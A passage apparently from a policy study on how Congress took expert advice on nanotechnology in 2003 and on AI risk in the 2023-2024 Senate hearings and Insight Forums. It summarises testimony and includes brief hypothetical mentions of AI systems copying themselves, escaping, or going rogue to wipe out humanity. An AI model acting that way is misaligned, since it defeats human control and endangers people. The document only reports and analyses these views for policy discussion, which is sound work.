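The bill that Boehlert and Honda introduced in February did not call for a study of whether molecular machines were feasible. After Peterson asked for one in April, the House added a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's newer name for his proposal. Critics of the final law wrote in Nanotechnology Now (2003) that the study in the House version would have determined what such machines could do and when someone might develop them.

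The final text instead required a one-time study of the "technical feasibility of molecular self-assembly for the manufacture of materials and devices". In self-assembly, molecules form a pattern without a machine to place them, as water does when it freezes into crystals. Chemists already used self-assembly every day, and the industry newsletter quoted in the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly* compared the study to asking whether a sharp knife could sharpen a stick.

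SpaceNews' *Technology could create $1 trillion global market* reports that House and Senate committee negotiators settled the final text, which was almost identical to the House bill. It is less clear who wanted this particular change. James Pethokoukis of *U.S. News* attributed it to an unnamed "savvy bill writer". He also quoted Mark Modzelewski, head of an industry group, the NanoBusiness Alliance, who defended the change by saying that neither scientists nor, ultimately, Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

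The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reproduces Modzelewski's public defense of the new wording. The institute was not a neutral source, since it had asked for the original study. Modzelewski had access to legislators, having testified at a U.S. Senate (2002) hearing on nanotechnology the previous September. He may well have asked for the new wording, but his defense of it does not prove that he did.

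The negotiators kept a reference to self-replicating devices in the law's second study, which concerned responsible development. But that study was to cover standards and safeguards, and legislators would have trouble deciding how much effort to put into those without knowing whether the devices were possible.

### Drexler and Smalley

The U.S. Congress passed the final bill on 18 and 20 November 2003, and it became law on 3 December. On 1 December, the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* had published four letters in which Drexler and Smalley argued about the question that the negotiators had dropped. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange.

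Smalley had argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space, and they would also be too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied in his first letter that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours. He argued that precise chemistry can't require fingers, because enzymes do it without them, as do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins.

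In his answer, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do the job, but he objected that enzymes work in water, and nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal that way. If Drexler's machines worked without water, Smalley argued, they would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had missed for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe it.

Drexler said he envisaged a tiny factory rather than enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together in chosen positions, preventing most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He cited his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, for the calculations. The factory would contain no swarms of roaming machines, which made grey goo seem less relevant to his plan, though he said such factories could build more factories.

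In his last and angriest letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together would usually produce a reaction, but not the one the builder wanted, because the atoms have to move along a particular path through many dimensions. He thought mechanical positioning could reliably perform very few reactions. He also took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as implicit agreement that the idea could not work.

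That last inference is weak, since someone can sincerely think a machine is possible without being able to show how to build it. Drexler also seems right that the fingers argument attacked a design he had not proposed. But Smalley had identified the central question of how many useful reactions a machine could carry out solely by positioning the reactants, and how reliably. Drexler relied on calculations and Smalley on a chemist's experience of reactions going wrong, and neither could point to an experiment that settled the matter.

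The New Atlantis (2004), a journal of technology and politics, argued that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas since he set them out in detail. This argument gives him too much credit, because a proposal for a machine that nobody can yet build is hard to refute, whether or not the machine would work.

Each man also had reasons to want his side to win. Smalley had spent a decade promoting federal research on nanotechnology and feared that talk of its dangers would reduce public support for it. Drexler chaired the Foresight Institute and wanted the government to back a large engineering project to build the machines he had proposed. He twice asked for an independent scientific review, but the one legislators had just ordered was on a different question.

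### The 2006 review

The Act assigned the study to the National Research Council, the part of the National Academies that carries out studies for the government. A council committee held a workshop of experts in February 2005 and published its findings in *A Matter of Size* (2006).

The committee dealt quickly with the question in the law. Self-assembly was feasible for both materials and simple devices, since manufacturers already used it to make products such as semi-permeable membranes and medical sensors. The committee then took up the broader question of whether people could build manufacturing systems that assemble complex products with molecular precision, which was close to the study the House had wanted. It thus widened an agenda that legislators had narrowed, whereas in the recombinant DNA debate scientists themselves had narrowed the agenda to epidemics.

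It began with the limits of self-assembly, which cannot correct mistakes. Suppose each join between two parts fails independently one time in a thousand. An object with 100 joins will come out right about 90 per cent of the time, but one with 10,000 joins only about once in 22,000 attempts. Complex products would therefore need further control, such as removing bad parts or guiding how the good ones move.

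The committee reviewed existing laboratory results. Researchers had used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can move single atoms, to carry out every step of a simple chemical reaction. Others had removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and put single phosphorus atoms into the crystal at selected places. These results showed that some reactions could be controlled mechanically, which counts against the broadest version of Smalley's objection. But the work was slow and very difficult, required nearly perfect surfaces, and was very far from a factory that could make large objects cheaply.

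The biological evidence also weakened Smalley's argument about water. Researchers had adapted proteins to work outside normal cell conditions and built a protein motor that they could stop and restart by adding and removing zinc. This suggests that enzyme-like tools have a wider range than Smalley allowed, though it does not show that Drexler's dry, mechanical factory would work.

The committee found that Drexler's arguments for his proposal used accepted science but lacked experimental demonstrations of many key ideas. Computer models could show that a structure would be stable, but not how to make it. The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of the proposed systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding researchers who could test the theory experimentally.

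Smalley had said that Drexler's assemblers could not work, but the committee did not agree that anyone knew this. Drexler had called his physical principles well established, but the committee did not think they were enough to predict what engineers could build.

### A study or another hearing

A study suited this dispute better than a hearing. Drexler and Smalley disagreed about reaction paths and error rates, and a member with five minutes for questions could not have tested either man's answers. The Council's committee had time to collect the experiments and work out which claims they supported. It also reported that most scientists and engineers in the field thought it was too early to predict what such systems could do. A hearing with only Drexler and Smalley would probably have omitted that view.

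The study also had weaknesses. The committee did not report how large the majority it described was, or how opinion varied among everyone else. The closest it came to giving a date was a calculation that if the smallest features in mass-produced chips kept halving every five years, industry would reach the scale of single atoms in about 40 years. That forecast was for chip-making, and the committee warned that the trend might not continue. Legislators who wanted to know how worried to be about self-copying machines would have learned more from a survey that asked many experts for probabilities.

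A study also can't settle every question raised at a hearing. Winner asked why nanotechnology deserved so much public money when schools were short of it. Chemistry couldn't answer that question, which was one for elected members to debate in public.

The larger problem was that the law's wording let the Council meet the requirement by showing only that self-assembly worked. Congress got an assessment of molecular machines only because the committee volunteered one. Before the vote, Boehlert could have called Drexler, Smalley and Modzelewski to a short hearing on the wording of the study requirement. The witnesses would not have settled whether molecular machines were possible, but members would have learned that "self-assembly" and "molecular manufacturing" were different things.

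## The Senate Judiciary subcommittee's AI hearings, 2023-2024

The House committee that held the 2003 nanotechnology hearing heard from neither of the scientists at the centre of the dispute. When a Senate subcommittee took up AI twenty years later, its first witness was Sam Altman, who ran the AI developer OpenAI. The company's chatbot, ChatGPT, had made the public aware of large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it.

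The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings called "Oversight of AI". Its chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, worked on them together. The first three were on 16 May, 25 July and 12 September 2023. Hearings on journalism and on deepfakes (faked images, video or audio of real people) followed, and the last hearing was on 17 September 2024. The table uses the witness list in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), a study of all six hearings and their 15 hours of testimony.

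| Hearing | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Sam Altman, OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM; Gary Marcus, New York University |
| Principles for Regulation | Dario Amodei, Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal; Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley |
| Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | William Dally, NVIDIA; Brad Smith, Microsoft; Woodrow Hartzog, Boston University |
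| The Future of Journalism | Danielle Coffey, News Media Alliance; Jeff Jarvis, City University of New York; Curtis LeGeyt, National Association of Broadcasters; Roger Lynch, Condé Nast |
| Election Deepfakes | David Scanlan, New Hampshire secretary of state; Zohaib Ahmed, Resemble AI; Ben Colman, Reality Defender; Rijul Gupta, Deep Media |
| Insiders' Perspectives | Helen Toner, Georgetown University; Margaret Mitchell, formerly Google; William Saunders, formerly OpenAI; David Evan Harris, University of California, Berkeley |

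Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but her own table lists eight of the 21 witnesses (38 per cent) as solely from industry. Three more, including Marcus and Bengio, are listed as both industry and research, and two used to work in industry. Counting all five would raise the share to 62 per cent. Of the remaining eight witnesses, four came from universities, three from the media and one from a state government. In her text, Leach gives the industry figure as ten of sixteen, which doesn't match the table.

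Even the lowest figure is about four times the corporate share that Ban and colleagues found across congressional hearings. No federal official testified at any of the six hearings, although the chair and the president belonged to the same party, and Ban and colleagues would expect committees to rely on officials in that case. Perhaps the senators thought that the companies knew more. No union testified either, although Blumenthal called the loss of jobs his biggest nightmare. The closest thing to union testimony in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the printed record of the first hearing, is a letter from a member of the union at Google's parent company. The letter is in the appendix, where a report from an advocacy group takes up more than 1,200 pages.

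### Leach's three narratives

Leach wanted to know how the industry influences what legislators take for granted about AI. She drew on Steven Lukes, who studied how power can shape what people think their interests are, and on Langdon Winner, the political theorist who testified on nanotechnology in 2003. Winner had argued in 1980 that a society has the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, before money and habit fix the early decisions in place.

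She worked from recordings and transcripts. She sorted the witnesses by sector, then marked passages of one to six lines, most about three, and grouped them into broad themes. As she went, she wrote memos on which understandings of AI the participants shared.

She found three claims that industry witnesses kept making and senators took up. The first was that AI will bring tremendous benefits, such as cures for cancer. The second was that AI is inevitable. Dally told the third hearing that the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first. She calls the third claim "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes American values and must stay ahead of foreign rivals.

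Leach argues that these narratives make light regulation seem like common sense. The prospect of huge future benefits makes present harms seem worth accepting, and the belief that nobody can stop AI makes restraining it seem pointless. She links the narratives to policies such as Montgomery's "precision regulation", which means rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, and Altman's request that new laws leave room for small companies and open-source developers. Gupta warned the senators against China's state-driven approach and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. Leach thinks that harms already happening, such as discrimination and AI's energy use, were overlooked.

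The transcripts support her point about inevitability. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. In May Booker said that nobody was pausing, and Marcus, who had signed the letter, agreed that a pause was unrealistic. In July Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause would happen. Two of the three witnesses at that hearing, Bengio and Russell, had also signed the letter, but he moved on without asking them about it.

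Her evidence on benefits is weaker. She argues that senators dropped the industry's caveats, and quotes Blumenthal's July remarks on curing cancer and stopping climate change. But her quotation ends just before he calls these "potentially productive uses", and it includes his remark that the hearing had hardly discussed them. She also classifies Senator Amy Klobuchar's phrase about an "American way of putting things in place" as AI nationalism, but Klobuchar was asking for guardrails and worried that the United States was deferring to countries that had acted first.

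Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation that slowed AI or limited the companies' power. But Altman had asked for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models, and Blumenthal had also proposed licensing. A licence that the government can refuse limits a company's power, whatever the company's motives for suggesting it.

Some of this is hard to avoid when one person codes 15 hours of talk. Leach reports no second coder, so it isn't clear that another reader would have found the same three narratives, and she does not count how often each one appears. She was also looking for framings that suited the industry, which may be why she says so little about fear of catastrophe, the main subject of the July hearing. She studied only one subcommittee, and witnesses elsewhere in the Senate may have told different stories. During the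 first hearing, Senator Alex Padilla went back and forth between it and another committee's session on AI in government. Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, reports that Senate subcommittees held two AI hearings on 12 September 2023, a day before the first of the closed Senate forums on AI.

### May 2023

In their opening statements, the three May witnesses mostly described risks that people could already see, and none mentioned human extinction. Altman was the vaguest, speaking of serious risks without naming a disaster. Montgomery mentioned bias, misinformation and misuse. Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of current AI, listed many more risks, including lies that could sway elections and markets, bad medical advice, and a chatbot that seemed to have played a part in a suicide.

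Thirteen senators asked questions, often about issues relevant to their own states or committees. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about songwriters. Klobuchar, who chaired the committee that handles election law, had gotten ChatGPT to invent a polling place. Hawley worried about companies using AI to manipulate voters and hold people's attention, and Lindsey Graham asked about lawsuits and armed drones. Several senators said that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and should not repeat the mistake.

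Blumenthal raised extinction by reading out a line in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear and pointed out that Altman still hadn't said what was. Altman then said he feared that his industry would cause "significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways, but he did not name one.

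John Kennedy of Louisiana was the other senator to raise the danger. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name the rules they would want. Montgomery talked about transparency, and Marcus wanted a safety review before any wide release. Altman wanted licences, independent audits and tests of whether a model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping. He did not tell Kennedy how likely he thought the danger was.

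Nobody gave or asked for a probability of catastrophe that morning, and the witnesses' estimates of timing were imprecise. Marcus suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or machines that match or exceed people at every relevant kind of task, might be 50 years away. He said that AI capable of much greater self-improvement could arrive in two years or in twenty. Altman thought more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away. Near the end, Marcus remarked that they had hardly talked about long-term risk. Altman said it had been appropriate to spend most of the time on current risks, though he wanted the senators to discuss later ones too.

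### July 2023

Ten weeks later, Blumenthal mentioned human extinction before any witness had spoken, because he had read their written statements. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) summarises Russell's statement, which listed extinction among the possible risks of AGI. Russell did not use the word in his spoken opening, so someone who only watched him speak would have heard a milder warning.

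All three witnesses raised severe risks unprompted, according to the second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, concentrated on biological weapons. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could help someone make them, and found that current models could supply some of the hard-to-find steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of them within two to three years. Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, warned about losing control of superhuman systems. Russell said most of his work in the past decade had been on how people could keep power over machines more powerful than themselves.

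The other senators mostly asked about more immediate problems. Klobuchar asked about fake political videos and telephone scams, and Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' incomes. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, the world's dependence on chips from Taiwan, and Kenyan workers who had been paid as little as $1.46 an hour to screen violent text for ChatGPT.

Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, tended to restate the witnesses' ranges as firmer forecasts. In his opening he said "a number of you" had put the worst biological dangers two years away. Amodei then said two to three years, and the other two witnesses gave no date for biology when they spoke. Later Blumenthal said he thought all three agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei put truly autonomous AI somewhat further off than the biological risks. Bengio said there was a lot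 of uncertainty and it could take a few years or a couple of decades. Bengio's correction is in the transcript, but a colleague who heard only Blumenthal's summary would have come away with a much shorter forecast than Bengio gave.

Bengio also came closest to giving a probability. He said that, by his calculations, good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely to appear. He did not give the initial probability, and no one asked for it. Cutting the chance from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent would justify almost any expense, but the same hundredfold cut would hardly matter if the chance was already one in a million. Russell, who spoke next, said designers of nuclear plants had once worked to a standard of one major core accident in 10,000 years and now worked to one in ten million years. He said the understanding of AI was still in its infancy by comparison.

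The July panel had no sceptic. All three witnesses treated loss of control as a serious possibility, whereas in May Marcus had at least doubted that AGI was close. The Future of Life Institute's Aguirre (2023), in *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*, applauded the committee for seeking out "thoughtful, leading experts", two of whom had signed the institute's letter. An advocacy group, like industry, could therefore have reason to be pleased with a witness list. At the next hearing Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, dismissed future models that might rival human intelligence as "science fiction". Senators thus heard the two views seven weeks apart, and neither side had to answer the other.

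### Quoting people who were not there

Of the senators, Hawley relied most directly on experts who were not testifying when he asked all three May witnesses about the pause letter. He described it as a call by about 1,000 technology leaders for a moratorium on any further AI development. Marcus corrected him, saying that about 27,000 people had signed and that the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus added that he had signed it in spirit, to draw attention to the problems, and would rather delay wide public release than research. Altman thought the letter's approach was wrong, and Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical.

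This exchange was useful partly because one of Hawley's witnesses, Marcus, happened to have signed the letter. Without him, the record would contain a wrong account of the letter and two company witnesses disagreeing with it. His answer also shows how little senators can learn from a signature. At least one of the 27,000 signatories did not literally want a six-month pause, so a senator could not count every name as support for one.

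No senator at either hearing read out the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that many AI researchers and executives signed in 2023. In July Blumenthal said only that many more experts than the three before him had mentioned an existential threat. He did quote the physicist Ernest Rutherford, from Russell's written testimony. Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, and Blumenthal took this as further proof that sceptics underestimate human ingenuity. But sceptics are sometimes right, and the same reasoning would have led Congress in 2003 to expect Drexler's molecular assemblers, which have not been built.

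The witnesses also cited people who were not present. Russell quoted the computing pioneer Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would take control. Bengio said his colleague Geoffrey Hinton had asked whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. Bengio also quoted Altman as having told the subcommittee that AI could go "terribly wrong", though Altman had said "quite wrong".

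### Should companies be in the room?

The best reason to call company leaders is that they know things nobody else can testify to. An oath is also more useful for such facts than for forecasts. Altman told the senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. When Hawley pressed Amodei about Google, Amodei accepted as broadly correct a press report that Google had invested $300 million for at least a tenth of Anthropic.

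Company witnesses don't always agree with each other, either. Altman wanted a new agency, but Montgomery didn't. Her prepared remarks, as reported in PBS's *Watch live*, already showed this difference. Graham questioned her sharply about it, and she later told Booker that she could imagine a need for something like a new agency. Leach's category of "industry" groups such witnesses together despite their disagreement, which gave senators more material for questions than witnesses who agreed would have.

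The objection to calling executives as witnesses is that they end up helping to write the rules for their own companies. Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which systems a law should cover, and Altman suggested a threshold based on computing power or abilities. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new agency. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send the names of people who could run it. Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for also meeting senators privately and "helping to guide what we're going to do". Booker told Altman that he believed in his values.

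Marcus warned the senators about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. His example was rules so burdensome that only big firms can follow them, which would keep out smaller rivals. Altman had just said that the burden should fall on companies like his and Google, not on startups. That answers the simplest version of the charge, but a company can support strict rules for itself and still gain from choosing what those rules measure. Leach worries that executives can influence how legislators see the problem even before anyone drafts a rule. She cites Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021), which found that technology executives had presented privacy as a matter of individual control at more than fifteen hearings of one Senate committee.

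Her worry is reasonable, but keeping executives out would not resolve it, because they would still meet senators privately, where no one could contradict them. In May Marcus, not a senator, noticed that Altman had avoided the question about his worst fear, which is an argument for seating a well-informed critic beside every executive. The July panel had two independent scientists, but they agreed with Amodei about most of the dangers and had little reason to challenge him.

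The subcommittee also sought inside knowledge from former employees at its sixth hearing. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists Saunders as a former member of OpenAI's technical staff and Mitchell as a former Google research scientist. Former employees know how a company works and no longer have to defend it, though their knowledge gradually goes out of date. Leach's table labels Saunders "formerly tech industry", and any tally of the industry's share of witnesses should probably not count people like him with serving executives. Leach quotes nobody from this hearing, so her examples do not show whether the former employees repeated or disputed the three narratives.

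Senators could also have asked the companies for documents. Amodei had discussed the bioweapons study with Blumenthal before describing it in public, and the study was the main evidence for the most specific warning either panel gave. No senator asked at the July hearing to see its results. Apart from the witnesses' prepared statements, the printed record of that hearing contains one submission, a newspaper article about the workers in Kenya.

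## The closed Senate AI forums of 2023

On 13 September 2023, a day after the subcommittee's third hearing, more than 65 senators attended a meeting on AI that was closed to the press and the public. The guests included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. The meeting was the first of nine AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate, hosted them with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

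When Schumer announced the forums that June, he said the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough, as Miller reports in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023). He cited experts who thought AI could make the world unrecognisable within a few years, and he hoped to build agreement on legislation faster than committees would. The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later said they had also chosen forums because AI does not fit neatly within any one committee's remit and because they wanted experts who seldom met to challenge each other.

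The last of these was a fair criticism of hearings such as Blumenthal's, where Dally dismissed superhuman AI seven weeks after Bengio and Russell had warned about it. A forum could bring all three into the same discussion.

The hosts chose the guests, moderated the discussion and invited every senator and relevant staff. Guests sent in written statements of up to five pages beforehand, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023). The working group's official list links to statements from every forum except the first. Schumer's office also published his prepared remarks, but there is no public transcript of the discussions.

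At the first forum, senators in the audience could submit written questions but could not question the guests aloud. This annoyed members of both parties. In The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*, Elizabeth Warren complains of billionaires lobbying behind closed doors "with no questions asked". Hawley, who had spent the summer questioning some of the same companies in public, called the arrangement ridiculous.

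### Who took part

Critics also objected to the guest list. The Daily Beast counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22 people expected at the first forum. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher and one of the 22, wrote that universities and advocacy groups were badly under-represented. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said the first forum would set the tone for the rest.

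The working group published the official lists in May 2024. They contain 174 entries for 169 people, because five people attended twice. The table sorts the entries by the position listed in each.

| Sector | First forum | Eight later forums | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, investors and trade associations | 19 (61%) | 57 (40%) | 76 (44%) |
| Non-profits and think tanks | 8 (26%) | 46 (32%) | 54 (31%) |
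| Universities | 1 (3%) | 20 (14%) | 21 (12%) |
| Labour unions | 3 (10%) | 13 (9%) | 16 (9%) |
| State officials and others | 0 | 7 (5%) | 7 (4%) |
| Total | 31 | 143 | 174 |

Some classifications are debatable. Eric Schmidt used to run Google but counts here as the chair of a think tank. Still, the critics were right about the first forum, where Raji was the only guest with a university post. The balance changed considerably in later forums. Venkatasubramanian himself took part in the second, and Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, a guest at the fourth, told Miller she was glad that the later forums included more diverse voices.

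Business still had about three times the share that Ban and colleagues found for corporations and trade associations at House legislative hearings. No serving federal official appears on any of the lists.

The range of guests also widened after most senators had stopped attending. The only senators Miller lists at the eighth forum, besides the four hosts, are Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla. Congressional staff filled much of the room that day, and the hosts heard the wider range of guests, but most senators who attended any forum saw only the one that executives dominated.

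### The eighth forum

The eighth forum, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", took place on the morning of 6 December 2023 and had 17 guests.

| Sector | Guests |
|---|---|
| Companies and investors | Vijay Balasubramaniyan, Pindrop; Martin Casado, Andreessen Horowitz; Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon Scientific; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic; Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI; Andrew Ng, AI Fund; Robert Playter, Boston Dynamics |
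| Universities | Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal; Huey-Meei Chang, Georgetown University; Renée Cummings, University of Virginia; Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley; Alexander Titus, University of Southern California |
| Non-profits and think tanks | Okezue Bell, Fidutam; Malo Bourgon, Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Janet Haven, Data & Society; Hodan Omaar, Information Technology and Innovation Foundation |
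| Labour unions | Amanda Ballantyne, AFL-CIO Technology Institute |

The forum had a better mix of opinion than the Senate had heard in public. Bengio and Russell now sat with Ng, a computer scientist and investor who thought fears of catastrophe were vastly overhyped, and Casado, whose firm invests in AI companies. In a preview of the forum, Axios said it often heard that focusing on doomsday was a distraction from nearer risks or a scare tactic to protect the biggest companies.

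The drawback was that each guest had little time to speak. The hosts planned an hour on risks and an hour on solutions, or about seven minutes per guest before subtracting any time the senators spent speaking.

Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" and asked the guests not to compare AI with fire, electricity or nuclear power. He also described the Future of Life Institute's letter as a call for a six-month pause on AI development, nearly the same mistake Hawley had made in May. Bengio and Russell could have corrected him, as Marcus had corrected Hawley, but without a transcript outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

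Schumer then asked each of the 17 guests to give a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" in thirty seconds or less, according to Miller. The question is not in his published statement. A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that advanced AI will end in catastrophe for humanity. The term began partly as a joke among AI researchers, and several guests found it surreal to hear the majority leader use it.

Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* reported that the answers were "all over the place" or that guests declined to give one. Bourgon gave a double-digit figure. He told Miller that he didn't care much whether the odds were those of a coin flip or Russian roulette, since either was unacceptable. Russell refused to give a number. Omaar said her figure was about the same as for other hypothetical but unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle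 accelerator.

Afterwards Schumer confirmed to Axios that the subject had come up, but would not give a p(doom) of his own. He said that some guests he had expected to be worried about catastrophe were less alarmed than he had thought, but did not name them. In the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, Schumer likewise described a calm discussion, while attendees described a clear divide over how large the risks were. Both accounts can be true, but a senator who heard only that the experts were calm might assume they agreed.

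### What is wrong with the question

A p(doom) is hard to interpret because "doom" could mean that everyone dies, that people survive but lose control of their future, or that some smaller disaster happens. The question also usually has no date, and it is unclear whether to assume that someone builds AGI.

Suppose a guest thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone builds AGI by 2050, and a 20 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone. The guest could honestly answer 20 per cent, assuming AGI is built, or 10 per cent, allowing for the chance that it isn't built by then. If the guest also expects Congress to pass a law that would halve the danger, the answer could be 5 per cent. Two guests with the same beliefs could therefore give figures that differ by a factor of four. A p(hope) is even vaguer, and the two numbers need not add up to 100 per cent, since AI might turn out neither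 disastrous nor wonderful.

Russell objected for a different reason, telling Miller that the danger was "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people would decide what happened rather than watch it like the weather. He is right that the probability depends on what governments do, but Schumer could have accounted for that by asking for the chance of catastrophe if Congress did nothing and the chance if it passed a particular law. In December Schumer asked how large the danger was, but not how much a law would reduce it. Bengio had said in July how much regulation might reduce the danger, but gave no starting figure.

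Schumer asked everyone present the same question about catastrophe, which no senator had done at the May or July hearing. This was a crude way to elicit forecasts, much like Brad Sherman's question about superhuman intelligence at the 2003 nanotechnology hearing. But Sherman's witnesses answered on the record, so anyone can still compare their forecasts with events.

Russell also said that a number of guests had put their p(doom) at zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. Nobody can check this without a list of the answers, and Russell was not a neutral observer of the people who disagreed with him. Having a financial interest also didn't always mean dismissing the risk, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sent people who worked on catastrophic risk.

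In his written statement, Ng argued that large companies had reason to exaggerate the danger, because doing so might bring rules that kept out smaller competitors, and that non-profits could raise money by fighting "phantoms". Guests told Miller that the group quickly rejected the idea that fear of AI was a ploy by big companies. The guests did not say what the counter-argument was.

### What the guests put in writing

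*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists texts by 15 of the 17 guests as "the statements made at the forum". This is misleading because the guests had written them in advance. Bourgon's is dated 29 November, a week before Schumer asked his question. The official list of May 2024 adds a statement by Chang, which leaves only Ballantyne without one.

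Among the statements by Bengio, Bourgon, Haven, Kaplan, Mądry, Ng, Omaar and Russell, only Ng's contains an overall probability. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, reached it by multiplying three guesses about the next 100 years:

- A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1 per cent.
- Other leading AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 per cent.
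- The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone: less than 1 per cent.

The product is one in ten million. Bourgon's figure in the room was at least a million times higher.

Ng called his calculation hypothetical and some of his assumptions debatable. The result is fragile, since it becomes one in 10,000 if each guess is ten times too low. The second guess also assumes that other AI systems work properly, but if companies train their systems in similar ways, they might all share a flaw. Still, Ng set out his steps, so a senator who doubted the result could ask about each one, which isn't possible with a thirty-second answer.

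The more worried guests described the risk in words rather than numbers. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, called human extinction the "most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. This suggests a probability above 50 per cent, but the figure he gave aloud could have been as low as 10 per cent. The two are consistent because the written claim applies only if alignment remains unsolved. A senator could easily miss that condition and misunderstand what Bourgon believed.

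Bengio, in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), called catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one", which one reader could take to mean 5 per cent and another 40. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, called further development towards AGI with current levels of safety "an unacceptable risk". Both wanted developers to prove to a regulator that a powerful system was safe, as drug companies must for a new medicine. Cohen and Brown had defended the opposite burden of proof for gene splicing in 1975.

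The two leading AI companies were more guarded. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, did not think existing systems were an imminent concern. He wrote that making AI safe might be easy, but that it was crucial to prepare for "less optimistic scenarios". Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, wrote that OpenAI wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements and forecasts based on data, but he supplied no forecast.

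Others thought it was the wrong subject. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, argued that "AI Doomerism" is itself a threat, because people who predict the end of humanity offer little or no data and may frighten legislators into bad rules. Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, wanted Congress to start with harms that AI was already causing, such as those in medicine and policing. She called hypothetical threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable". That overstates the problem, since researchers can test parts of a forecast, such as whether a model helps someone make a weapon, even though nobody can test the whole of it in advance. Haven herself cited an experiment of this kind, and Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*, described a company that had been running such experiments since February.

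Omaar (2023), in her statement *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, compared AI with particle accelerators, recalling unrealized fears that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists could answer those fears by pointing out that cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions in nature for billions of years, but there is no such record for machines smarter than people. Omaar was more persuasive when she wrote that policymakers could not know which group of experts was right. She proposed an institute that would define AGI, test for signs of it and plan a response.

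The statements show why these people disagreed, probably better than the numbers would have. They don't show clearly how far apart these people were, because only Ng gave a figure, one in ten million, and the others described the risk in words.

### The roadmap of May 2024

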